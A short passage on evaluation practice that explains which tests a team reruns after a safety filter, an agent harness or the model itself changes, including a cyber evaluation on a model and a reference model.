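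The team doesn't always have to repeat every test. If only a safety filter has changed, the team can rerun just the tasks that the old filter blocked and the easy control tasks. If the agent harness has changed, it should rerun the cyber evaluation on both Model X and the reference model, but it can keep the mathematics scores. If the model itself has changed, the team should start again with the baseline, because the old predictions no longer apply.
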